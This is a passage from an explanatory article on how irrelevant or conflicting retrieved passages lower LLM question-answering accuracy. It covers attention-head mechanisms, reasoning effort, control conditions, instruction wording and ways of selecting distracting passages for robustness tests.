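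| Calculator. | Random word | −0.2 | slightly lower |
| Computers are useful. | Irrelevant, other topic | −1.1 | a third as high |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Irrelevant, other topic | −2.3 | a tenth as high |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Conflicting | −2.6 | a thirteenth as high |

The longer sentence about computers lowered Berlin's score almost as much as the false claim about Munich. The false claim is still more likely to change the answer, because it also raises Munich's score. These figures come from one question, but the team then studied the effect on many questions in five open models.

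They followed the information through the network step by step. A model stores a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and every layer adds to those numbers. Layers called MLPs add information associated with the token, such as facts about Germany at the word "Germany". Adding an irrelevant sentence barely changed this step, so the model still had its information about Germany. The same layers also added information about computers at the word "Computers".

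Some attention heads carry content from earlier tokens to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Kukreja and colleagues call this parroting. To confirm that the heads were copying, the researchers replaced the information at one earlier token while keeping the heads' weights fixed. The heads' output shifted toward the replacement word.

Other heads, in the middle layers, respond to text that could be the answer, such as a city name when the question asks for a capital. These heads gave little weight to unrelated text. The models were therefore not treating "computers" as a possible capital, yet the right answer lost support.

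The team next replaced the output of all the heads in the middle layers, at the last position, with their output from a run without the irrelevant text. This restored 41% to 90% of the logit the right answer had lost, depending on the model and the length of the text. But the same change removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a gold passage, so it would protect a RAG system from irrelevant passages largely by stopping it from using helpful ones.

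To find a more selective fix, Kukreja and colleagues looked for individual heads that gave weight to the irrelevant text and also gave less support to the right answer. They call these intrusion heads. The information these heads took from the irrelevant text raised the scores of related words but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support because the heads passed on less information from the question. A head's weights always add up to one, so any weight on "Computers" leaves less for "capital" and "Germany".

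Blocking intrusion heads from attending to the added text shifts the weight they placed on it to the rest of the prompt. If a head had placed 20% of its weight on the added text, its other contributions grow by a quarter. The team blocked about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, and recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy that models had lost to distractors. Recovery ranged from 49% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two passages, to 63% on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The models kept most of the benefit of gold passages. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also attend to useful text, recovered only about 30%.

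None of the twenty strongest intrusion heads were among the heads that produce contextual entrainment. This is good evidence that, at least in these models, copying a wrong word and losing support for the right one are separate problems.

The models were small and old by current standards. The accuracy results come from versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B that had not been trained to follow instructions, all released in 2023 or 2024. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, was used only in the analysis of the network. Blocking heads also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. Zhang and colleagues found that meaningless text changes the answers of much newer models, but their results don't show that the same kind of heads are responsible.

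Lost support should produce different results from copying in an injection test. Accuracy should fall even when the passage contains no possible answer, and most of the wrong answers should be ones the model might have given without the passage. The degradation rate can then be high while the adoption rate stays near zero. Answers should change most often on questions where the model was already unsure.

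Two results fit this last prediction. Across 1,690 questions, Zhang and colleagues found that adding text changed accuracy more on questions where the model had been less certain without it. The rank correlation was a modest 0.21 when they used separate samples to measure certainty and change, and uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of distracting texts from zero to ten, the models' probabilities spread over more candidate words.

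### Wrong steps in reasoning

In problems with several steps, a model can also fail by building an irrelevant fact into its solution. Yang and colleagues designed their arithmetic benchmark, GSM-DC, to detect this. Their program first generates a network of quantities in which each one depends on others, and picks out the chain of steps that leads to the answer. It then adds quantities that the answer does not depend on and turns everything into sentences.

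In one easy problem, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, and Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets Science Park has, and the answer is four. An irrelevant sentence compares two kinds of shop on the Engineering Campus. A hard version adds at least ten such sentences, some about other shops in Science Park.

Because the program has every correct step, it can score the working as well as the answer. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use all the necessary quantities and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right.

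Accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy dropped from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. The scores are low even with one distractor partly because a single mistake makes the whole solution count as wrong. The problems also use an unusual arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by five, so 4 × 4 equals 1. Final answers stayed correct more often than the working did, so a test that scores only answers would miss some of the distractors' effect.

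Yang and colleagues also report that distractors do more harm in longer problems. They describe the error rate as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems. That exponent doesn't fit their own scores, because it would turn an error rate of 57% with one distractor into more than 200% with fifteen. The formula is therefore unsuitable for predicting how much a given number of distractors will lower accuracy.

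The evidence that distractors cause arithmetic errors, and not only wrong choices of steps, comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The team trained one copy on problems without distractors and tested it on problems with them. On problems with up to 15 steps, it chose the right path in 41.3% and also got the calculations right in 35.9%. About 13% of its right-path solutions contained an arithmetic error, compared with 2% for a copy trained on problems with distractors. This difference almost disappears on problems with 16 or more steps. The evidence is indirect because it compares two kinds of training, not the same model with and without distractors.

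Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence from a stronger model. They used a language model to classify GPT-5.4's mistakes on questions where adding invented words had changed its accuracy by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the mistakes that appeared with the added words were calculation errors, 25% involved wrong rules or concepts, and only 6% came from solving the wrong problem. Invented words contain no quantities that a model could use by mistake, so added text can evidently disrupt a calculation without supplying a false step. It can also prevent calculation errors, which made up 37% of the mistakes that disappeared.

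When a model uses an irrelevant number from a passage in its calculation, the error is hard to identify from the answer alone. If the model adds that number to a correct subtotal, the result appears nowhere in the passage, so the adoption rate won't include it. Testers have to read the working to tell whether the model used the irrelevant number or miscalculated.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

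Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much effort the model puts into it. More reasoning could give a model time to reject a misleading passage or catch an arithmetic error, but it could also give the model more chances to use the passage. Three studies reach different results.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer in prompts with distractors, and that distractors more similar to the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the team concludes that models reason longer about similar text because they mistake it for useful information. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave much more attention to distractors in the problems it got wrong than in those it got right.

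A distractor can lengthen the reasoning and lower accuracy at the same time, so these results don't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. A model may write more because it is already stuck. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found that on ordinary math problems, longer attempts by Qwen3-4B were less often correct, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. But when attempts followed the same plan, length made almost no difference to accuracy for most of the reasoning models tested.

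Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev found in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, that long irrelevant text can shorten reasoning instead of lengthening it, and can lower accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues set the amount of reasoning themselves, which makes cause and effect clearer. When they raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low, invented words changed its accuracy on individual MMLU-Pro questions much less. Raising it from medium to high did not reduce the losses on the worst-affected tenth of questions. At high effort, calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

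Asking GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, to work step by step cut its average loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 points to 6.4. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the loss fell only from 11.8 points to 7.6. This difference makes sense because writing out the steps can expose a miscalculation but can't supply a missing fact.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that bring up conflicting or unhelpful search results. It tested OpenAI's reasoning models at three levels of effort on the 111 hardest questions. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of correct answers.

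| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| o3 | 13 | 19 | 16 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that more reasoning brings no reliable gain, and suggest that long reasoning may amplify misleading evidence. The table supports the conclusion but not the suggestion. The apparent decline for o4-mini is only one question at each step, and o3 did better at high effort than at low. The team also doesn't report scores without search results for each effort level, so the figures can't show whether effort changed how much harm those results did. o3 and o4-mini also ran their own searches, and may have found different pages at different effort levels.

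The same study shows more clearly that pasting search results into the prompt can make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. On a larger set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 22.4% without search results to 11.0% with them. The drop was steepest on facts that never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%. On facts that change quickly, its score rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. An updated version of the model fell less, from 19.3% to 15.4% overall. Reasoning models don't always do worse with search results. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output improved from 0.9% to 10.6%, but it had answered almost no questions correctly without them.

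The three studies conflict less than they seem to because they added different kinds of text. The invented words suggested no wrong answer, so the models mainly had to avoid their own slips, and a little reasoning prevented many of them. The distractors in NoisyBench and the search results in SealQA could suggest wrong answers. Reasoning about such text may lead a model to reject it or to accept it, and neither study separates these effects.

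There is good evidence that some reasoning is better than none when the added text is meaningless. It is still unclear whether more reasoning protects a model from a passage that suggests a wrong answer. To find out for a particular model, a tester can ask the same questions with and without the passages at several levels of reasoning effort. The test without passages is needed because extra reasoning can also raise accuracy on the clean questions, and a higher score with passages might reflect only that.

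## Setting up the comparison conditions and the instruction

Comparing scores with and without passages shows that accuracy fell, but not why. The model may have performed worse because the prompt was longer, taken a wrong answer from the passage, or failed to read the passage properly. Testers can separate these causes by asking the same questions under five conditions.

| Condition | Text above the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" |
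|---|---|
| Closed-book | None |
| Neutral filler | Text about volcanic soil, as long as the injected passage |
| Injected passage only | Lincoln's eldest son was born on August 1, 1843. |
| Gold passage only | Lincoln was born on February 12, 1809. |
| Gold plus injected passage | Both sentences about the Lincolns |

The model, the instruction and the scoring have to stay the same in all five conditions. The injected passage here is irrelevant to the question, but the same design works with a conflicting one.

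### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions under each condition and gets 70% right closed-book, 68% with filler, 55% with only the injected passage, 92% with only the gold passage, and 84% with both passages.

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book and filler | 70 − 68 = 2 points | The effect of length |
| Filler and injected only | 68 − 55 = 13 points | Distraction from known answers |
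| Gold only and gold plus injected | 92 − 84 = 8 points | Failure to select the right passage |
| Gold only and closed-book | 92 − 70 = 22 points | The benefit of the gold passage |

The filler and the injected passage are the same length, so the 13-point difference between them must come from what the injected passage is about. The injected passage doesn't contain the right answer, so almost all the correct answers the model could lose are ones it knew from training. A tester who ran only the closed-book and injected-only conditions would report a 15-point loss and couldn't tell how much of it was due to length.

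The 8 points have a different cause. The right answer is in the prompt, and the model can find it when the gold passage is alone but not when the second passage is added. Some of this loss may also be due to the longer prompt. A sixth condition, with the gold passage plus filler, would measure how much.

The gold-only condition also reveals whether a model ignores all passages. Such a model would score 70% in all five conditions, with no improvement from the gold passage.

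All these differences are net figures. The 13-point drop could come from losing 13 correct answers, or from losing 16 and gaining 3, so testers also compare the answers question by question.

### Checking the gold passage

In the example, the model still misses 8% of the questions when given only the gold passage. It may have misread the passage, the answer key may be wrong, or the passage may not contain enough to answer the question.

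*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to check for missing information. It defines a context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given written instructions and one example, classified 93% of 115 hand-labeled cases correctly, so testers can automate much of this check.

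Checking whether the context is sufficient is worthwhile even when a dataset comes with its own passages. The same classifier labeled 55.4% of a sample of 500 MuSiQue questions as lacking sufficient context, even though each question comes with 20 text snippets. Joren and colleagues had cut the text off at 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference.

The definition doesn't use the answer key, so a passage that gives Lincoln's birth year as 1811 also counts as sufficient. Testers therefore have to check separately that the gold passage supports the listed answer. A context with an unresolved contradiction counts as insufficient, which can affect the gold-plus-injected condition when the injected passage conflicts with the gold passage. If the model has no knowledge of its own about the question, it may have no basis for choosing between the passages, and a wrong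 choice is not clearly a failure of selection.

### Choosing neutral filler

Filler should add only length, but some kinds hurt performance for other reasons. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, added about 4,000 tokens of different kinds of filler to MMLU questions and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
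| The same kind of text, hidden from the model's attention | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

If blank space were the control, length would seem to lower the score by 23 points, and a distracting passage that lowered it by 10 points would look helpful by comparison.

Using hidden text as a comparison condition is a less obvious mistake. The 2025 paper *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* describes an experiment that blocked the model from attending to the extra tokens without changing the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 hidden tokens, performance still dropped by at least 7.9% for both a Llama and a Mistral model, and the paper concluded that length alone does harm.

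Liu argues that hiding tokens measures something else, because it leaves a long gap in the position numbering that does not occur in training. In a separate task, models had to find a four-digit code in a long prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B found it in 96% to 99% of cases with 32,000 tokens of visible filler, but in about half of cases when the same filler was hidden. Visible statements in the same wording as the evidence, some of which gave a rival code for the same item, reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21% in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

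This is good evidence for using visible text as filler, but it is weaker evidence that length is harmless, because the task is artificial and the models that performed it have at most 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that invented words changed the answers of the much stronger GPT-5.4. Testers should therefore measure the effect of filler on their own model. Ordinary prose on another subject is a reasonable choice. It should go where the injected passage would go and have the same number of tokens.

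### Separating length from topic when the answer is in the prompt

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) ran the sixth condition from the worked example. They used 270 questions about long documents such as reports and manuals. Each question came with the document that answers it, alone, with two or four distracting documents on a similar topic, or with two or four random ones.

The random documents were distractors the team had collected for other questions, so both sets came from the same kinds of sources and had the same range of lengths (10 to 40 pages). The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5 mini.

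| Added documents | Similar topic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Two | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Four | 70.7% | 74.8% |

Adding four documents on a similar topic lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while adding four random documents lowered it by 1.5 points. The 1.5-point drop is an estimate of the effect of length, and the other 4.1 points come from the topic. The difference between the two kinds of document is statistically significant when the results for two and four documents are pooled (p = 0.016).

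With four documents, the median prompt was about 6% longer in the similar-topic condition, so the lengths don't match exactly. The result also varies by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four similar documents (72.6%) than with four random ones (71.1%). Grok 4.3 did worse with four similar documents but not with two. Luo and colleagues call the effect directional, and the design is more useful than the effect's size.

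Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, found neither effect. Canedo gave models short facts from a database, such as the country a university is in, and always included the facts needed for the answer. Adding other facts, up to a total of 200, lowered the average F1 score from 0.752 to 0.730, which is within chance variation. Replacing related facts with facts about unrelated subjects also made no measurable difference. Short, separate facts may be easier to search than hundreds of pages of prose.

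Neither experiment measures whether added passages distract a model from answers it already knows, since the right answer was normally somewhere in the prompt. Measuring this requires the injected-only condition and a way to tell which answers the model knew.

### Questions the model knows and questions it doesn't

Questions should be scored differently depending on whether the model answered them correctly in the closed-book condition. If it did, failing to answer correctly when given the passage counts as a loss of knowledge. Otherwise the model has no right answer to lose, so the best response to an irrelevant passage is to abstain by saying that it doesn't know.

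Yeh and Li (2026) split their questions this way in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B on 200 trivia questions, 150 of which the model had answered correctly closed-book. Relevant documents contain the answer or partly support it.

| Document | Known: right | Known: wrong | Known: abstained | Unknown: right | Unknown: wrong | Unknown: abstained |
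|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

On unknown questions, accuracy is close to zero with both distracting and random documents, so it doesn't show the main difference between them. Distracting documents led to wrong answers on a quarter of these questions, and random ones on about 2%. On known questions, accuracy is misleading because it makes random documents look more harmful than distracting ones, although the random documents caused hardly any wrong answers.

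The version of Gemma without instruction training answered 89.4% of its known questions correctly when given a random document. Random text therefore doesn't necessarily stop a model of this kind from recalling a fact, and the instruction-trained version was mostly declining to answer.

Abstention also needs its own closed-book baseline. Joren and colleagues found that adding passages lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this fall is desirable because some passages contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, models still often answered incorrectly. They also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases, partly from what they already knew and partly by guessing or by combining a fragment of the passage with their own knowledge. A correct answer with an insufficient passage therefore doesn't prove that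 the passage had no influence.

Many testers keep only the questions the model answers correctly without retrieved passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) describes asking each question with the instruction to use "your own knowledge only", then dropping those the model missed before measuring how often passages override its knowledge. This cleanly measures how often the model loses a correct answer, but it can't show whether a passage turns "I don't know" into a confident error.

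Selecting questions from a single closed-book run also includes some that the model guessed correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. It will guess about 10 of those correctly, so the tester keeps 70 questions as known. If the tester asks those 70 again with no passage, the model will get the 60 it knows and about 2.5 of the 10 it guessed. Its score drops by about 7.5 answers, or 11%, although nothing was added to the prompt.

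Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, use a stricter rule: they count a belief as the model's own only if the model gives the same answer across several wordings of the prompt and rejects the alternative. Even with this rule, measuring the baseline in a fresh closed-book run is safer than reusing the run that selected the questions.

### Tests that remove the model's own knowledge

Some benchmarks prevent the model from answering from its own knowledge, as Basmov and colleagues do with invented facts, so they measure reading rather than robustness.

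Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Placeholder-RAG, described in *PRGB Benchmark*. They wrote documents about real people, events and things but left a placeholder where the answer should be. For each run, the program fills the placeholder with a different value of the right type, such as another date, and updates the answer key to match. A model that answers from memory will get these questions wrong. The standard setup tries three values per question and averages the scores.

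One question is when Mozart performed the Turkish March. The date in the gold passage is November 9, 1786, but an irrelevant passage describes the singer Bobby McFerrin performing it on October 7, 1783. GPT-4o answered with McFerrin's date. It failed to select the right passage, and answering from memory couldn't have hidden that failure.

The benchmark also varies how closely the irrelevant passages relate to the question. On its Chinese questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 95.3% when all five irrelevant passages were about distant subjects and 80.8% when four of the five were about closely related ones. The larger Qwen2.5 72B fell only from 95.6% to 92.9%.

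Of the five conditions, Placeholder-RAG covers gold only and gold plus injected. Its answers are made up, so a closed-book condition would be pointless, and the benchmark can't show whether a passage overrides a fact the model learned in training.

It also doesn't remove parametric knowledge completely. Many of the subjects are well known, so a model may answer with the true value it learned in training instead of the substitute. This could partly explain a low score on Placeholder-RAG, even though an injection test with conflicting passages would reward the same behavior. Invented subjects such as the Zogloxians avoid this problem.

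### How the instruction decides what counts as an error

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how much can depend on the instruction. The study used a small RAG system that ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on an ordinary computer. The prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to say "Not enough information". Each condition had 147 runs, drawn from 37 questions about well-known facts.

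| Condition | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 83.7% | 0% |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the model followed the prompt and abstained on all 147 questions. As an injection test, this is a score of 0%, because the model gave none of the answers it knew, but the same replies would have scored 100% if abstention had counted as correct.

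The closed-book condition also used a different instruction, which told the model to answer from its own knowledge. The two conditions behind the fall from 83.7% to 0% therefore differ in both passages and instruction, as Fasolino acknowledges. The experiment doesn't include a condition with irrelevant passages and an instruction that lets the model use its own knowledge, which would show whether the passages distract it.

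Strict instructions can also distort comparisons between models. Tan and colleagues point out that models that follow instructions better are more likely to refuse when the prompt tells them to. Such models would therefore score lower on questions they could have answered from memory.

Canedo retracted a finding because of mismatched instructions. Canedo first told models to use only the provided facts when there were any, and to answer as best they could when there were none. On questions that needed four steps, adding correct facts seemed to lower F1 by 0.338. When both conditions used the facts-only instruction, the facts raised F1 by 0.147, although with only 12 such questions this gain could be due to chance. Without any facts, six models averaged 0.299 when they could answer freely and 0.035 under the facts-only instruction.

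A simple way to match the instructions is to keep the whole prompt and replace only the block of facts, as Canedo did with "No facts are available." The requested format should also be the same in every condition. Canedo's strict prompt asked for a fixed answer format and a list of evidence, while a more permissive one let the models reply freely. The comparison between the two prompts reversed when Canedo changed how the scoring program read free-form replies.

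Clean controls need checking as well. In an earlier version of Fasolino's experiment, a rounding rule always altered at least one passage, even in the condition that was supposed to have no altered passages. In the new version, Fasolino confirms that the two prompts are identical when nothing is meant to change, then runs both to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The wording of the answers differed in about 12% of these pairs, but the number of correct answers was almost the same (115 and 114).

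### Choosing the wording

With conflicting passages, the instruction can matter more than the passage. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put the same false sentence above the same 100 questions with two different instructions. When instructed to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told that the document might contain errors and to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, but Llama 4 Maverick still gave it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

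Leaving out the instruction doesn't make the test neutral. When given only the false sentence and the question, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini gave the false answer about 98% to 99% of the time on a larger set of 450 questions. Much of this was reasonable, because the three models had answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly closed-book, and on the rest the sentence was the best evidence they had.

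Telling a model to rely on memory doesn't always stop a passage from changing its answer. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this instruction on multiple-choice questions. It chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and only 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it. These passages were more detailed than a single false sentence, which may explain why they had more effect. They also came from datasets in which a question can have two acceptable answers, so changing the answer wasn't necessarily a factual mistake. Making the instruction stronger or weaker changed the scores but not the pattern across the kinds of passage.

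The table compares the main options for a question whose answer the model knows.

| Instruction | Correct response to an irrelevant passage | Correct response to a conflicting passage | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | Abstain | The passage's answer | Keeping to the supplied text |
| Use the passages and your own knowledge | The right answer | Usually the right answer | Robustness in ordinary use |
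| Use your own knowledge, because the passages may be wrong | The right answer | The right answer | Ignoring text on request |
| Point out any disagreement | The right answer | Both answers, with the conflict explained | Noticing a conflict |
| No instruction | The right answer | Depends on what the user wants | The model's default behavior |

For most injection tests, the second option fits best. A tester could write: "Answer the question. Use the passages if they help, and your own knowledge if they don't. If neither gives you the answer, say 'I don't know'." This instruction makes sense in all five conditions, as long as the closed-book prompt says there are no passages. It also lets the model abstain on questions it can't answer.

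Someone testing a finished product should also use the product's own instruction, which is often the strict one. Under a strict instruction, the scoring has to change because the model should abstain in the closed-book and filler conditions, and when given only an irrelevant passage. It should give the right answer only in the two conditions with a gold passage. The difference between those two conditions still measures failure to select the right passage, but the test no longer measures distraction from known answers.

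## Choosing and checking irrelevant passages

The choice of irrelevant passages strongly affects how far accuracy falls in an injection test. Testers usually get these passages from one of four sources.

| Source | Example for "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" | What it represents in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | A paragraph about volcanic soil | A search that fails completely, or leftovers from an earlier task |
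| Same-topic text | A paragraph about Lincoln's work as a lawyer | A search that finds the right document but the wrong part of it |
| Top-ranked search results without the answer | A paragraph about his eldest son's birth | An ordinary search |
| Generated passages | An invented story about a neighbor of Lincoln's who was born in 1811 | Rare but harmful text, or a collection too small to supply real examples |

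### Random and same-topic text

Random text is very easy to collect and rarely contains the answer. It works well as neutral filler, but a modern search system may screen out most of it before it reaches the model.

*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) summarizes *The Power of Noise* (2024) as finding that random passages did not affect answer quality, while passages on the question's topic lowered it. The finding about random passages does not hold in general, because random documents lowered the scores of the seven models in NoisyBench by 6 to 14 points on average.

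Unrelated text can also affect a model's judgments without impairing its ability to look up simple facts. Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, kept the information about a company fixed and increased the unrelated text around it from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Models could still find a disclosed risk when asked about it directly, but the disclosure no longer had a measurable effect on their investment judgments. A test with only factual questions would not detect this effect.

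The simplest same-topic passages are the paragraphs around the gold passage in its source document. In *Magic Mushroom*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected such paragraphs from Wikipedia pages and used GPT-4 to confirm that each one was accurate and did not reveal the answer, even indirectly.

In an irrelevant passage, sharing a topic with the question matters less than linking the question to a possible wrong answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, tested this with questions such as "In what city was Julius Erving born?" The listed answer is New York City, and the team chose Baltimore as the wrong one. Their unrelated passage describes another man's house in Baltimore. The partially related passage puts a paragraph about Erving, a basketball player, next to one about Baltimore. For the related passage,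 GPT-4 Turbo invented a connection between Erving and Baltimore, such as a memorable game he played there.

The models chose between their own earlier answer, the wrong answer and "I'm not sure". The table shows how often they switched to the wrong answer.

| Model | Unrelated | Partially related | Related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
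| Gemini Pro | 5.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.2% | 85.1% | 83.5% |

A passage that mentioned both Erving and Baltimore had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro unless it connected the two. These models are several generations old, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also chose "I'm not sure" on 72.3% of questions with the unrelated passage but 28.3% with the related one. It therefore kept its original answer about 22% of the time with unrelated text and 49% with related text. As in Yeh and Li's experiment, counting only unchanged answers would make the unrelated text look more harmful.

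### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues replace categories like these with a number. They give a model one irrelevant passage and the question, with an instruction to answer only from the passage and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect (DE) of passage p for question q is the probability that the model does not abstain:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

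If the model would abstain with a probability of 0.9, the distracting effect is 0.1. The program reads the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" directly, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This takes so little compute that the program can score thousands of passages, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities. The team calls a passage with a score above 0.8 a hard distractor and one below 0.2 a weak distractor.

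The score measures only whether the model would answer. A model that ignores the instruction and gives the right date from memory scores as high as one that copies a wrong date. Falcon-3-3B had very high scores partly because it often failed to abstain, whatever the passage was about. For this reason, Amiraz and colleagues use the score to rank passages for the same question. Their fixed cutoffs for hard and weak distractors are less reliable, because almost every passage will look hard if the model rarely abstains.

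One of their questions asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A generated passage mentions a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and states twice that this belief is wrong. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* when this passage followed the gold passage, but it answered correctly when the second passage was instead about other Willie Nelson songs in other films.

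The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage had a distracting effect of at least 0.97 for all three models with 3 billion parameters, between 0.31 and 0.44 for the models with 7 or 8 billion, and only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage, because scores from different models correlate strongly. This helps when the tested model's probabilities aren't available and another model has to do the scoring. But the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage would be a poor choice for testing a large model, so the scoring model should be as similar as possible to the tested one.

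To test whether the score predicts a drop in accuracy, the team added a weak or a hard distractor to prompts that already contained the gold passage. They used questions from Natural Questions and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with the gold passage alone.

| Model | Accuracy with gold only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
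|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Hard distractors lowered every model's score much more than weak ones did. Both add a passage to the prompt, so the gap between them, 5 to 8 points, is a better estimate of the effect of the distracting content. Llama-3.3-70B lost the least to hard distractors, but its score still fell by about 6 points even though the prompt contained the right answer.

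### Passages from a search system

A tester can collect realistic distractors by running each question through a search system, removing every passage that contains the answer and keeping the highest-ranked of the rest. Amiraz and colleagues did this with a copy of Wikipedia. For a question about when the series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005), the search returned a paragraph from the same article as the gold passage, saying that episodes from a different dubbing company aired on that channel on September 29, 2007. This paragraph had a distracting effect of 1.00 for all seven models. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even when the gold passage was also in the prompt.

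Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results by comparing each passage closely with the question, made the top irrelevant passages even more distracting. Irrelevant passages that resemble an answer closely enough to rank highly also tend to mislead the language model.

When Cuconasu and colleagues compared four search setups, they also found that setups that retrieved more relevant passages returned more distracting ones. With search based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results. This figure doesn't measure how many questions the model got wrong because of a distractor, although the paper's conclusion describes these passages as lowering accuracy on more than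 60% of the questions.

Better search still improved accuracy overall. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51% of questions correctly with plain keyword search and 69% with embeddings and a reranker, because the relevant passages helped more than the distractors hurt. The main consequence for testers is that distractors collected with an old or simple search system may be too easy.

Good search can also leave few irrelevant passages near the top. Amiraz and colleagues therefore tried a modified search that looks for text related to the question but not to its answer. It subtracts the answer's embedding from the question's before comparing the result with the stored passages:

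E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λE_D(a)

Here E_Q(q) is the embedding of the question, E_D(a) is the embedding of the answer, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. With λ = 0.5, the search returned nearly the same passages as before. With λ = 2, the results drifted off topic and the average distracting effect fell to 0.08. The team used λ = 1.

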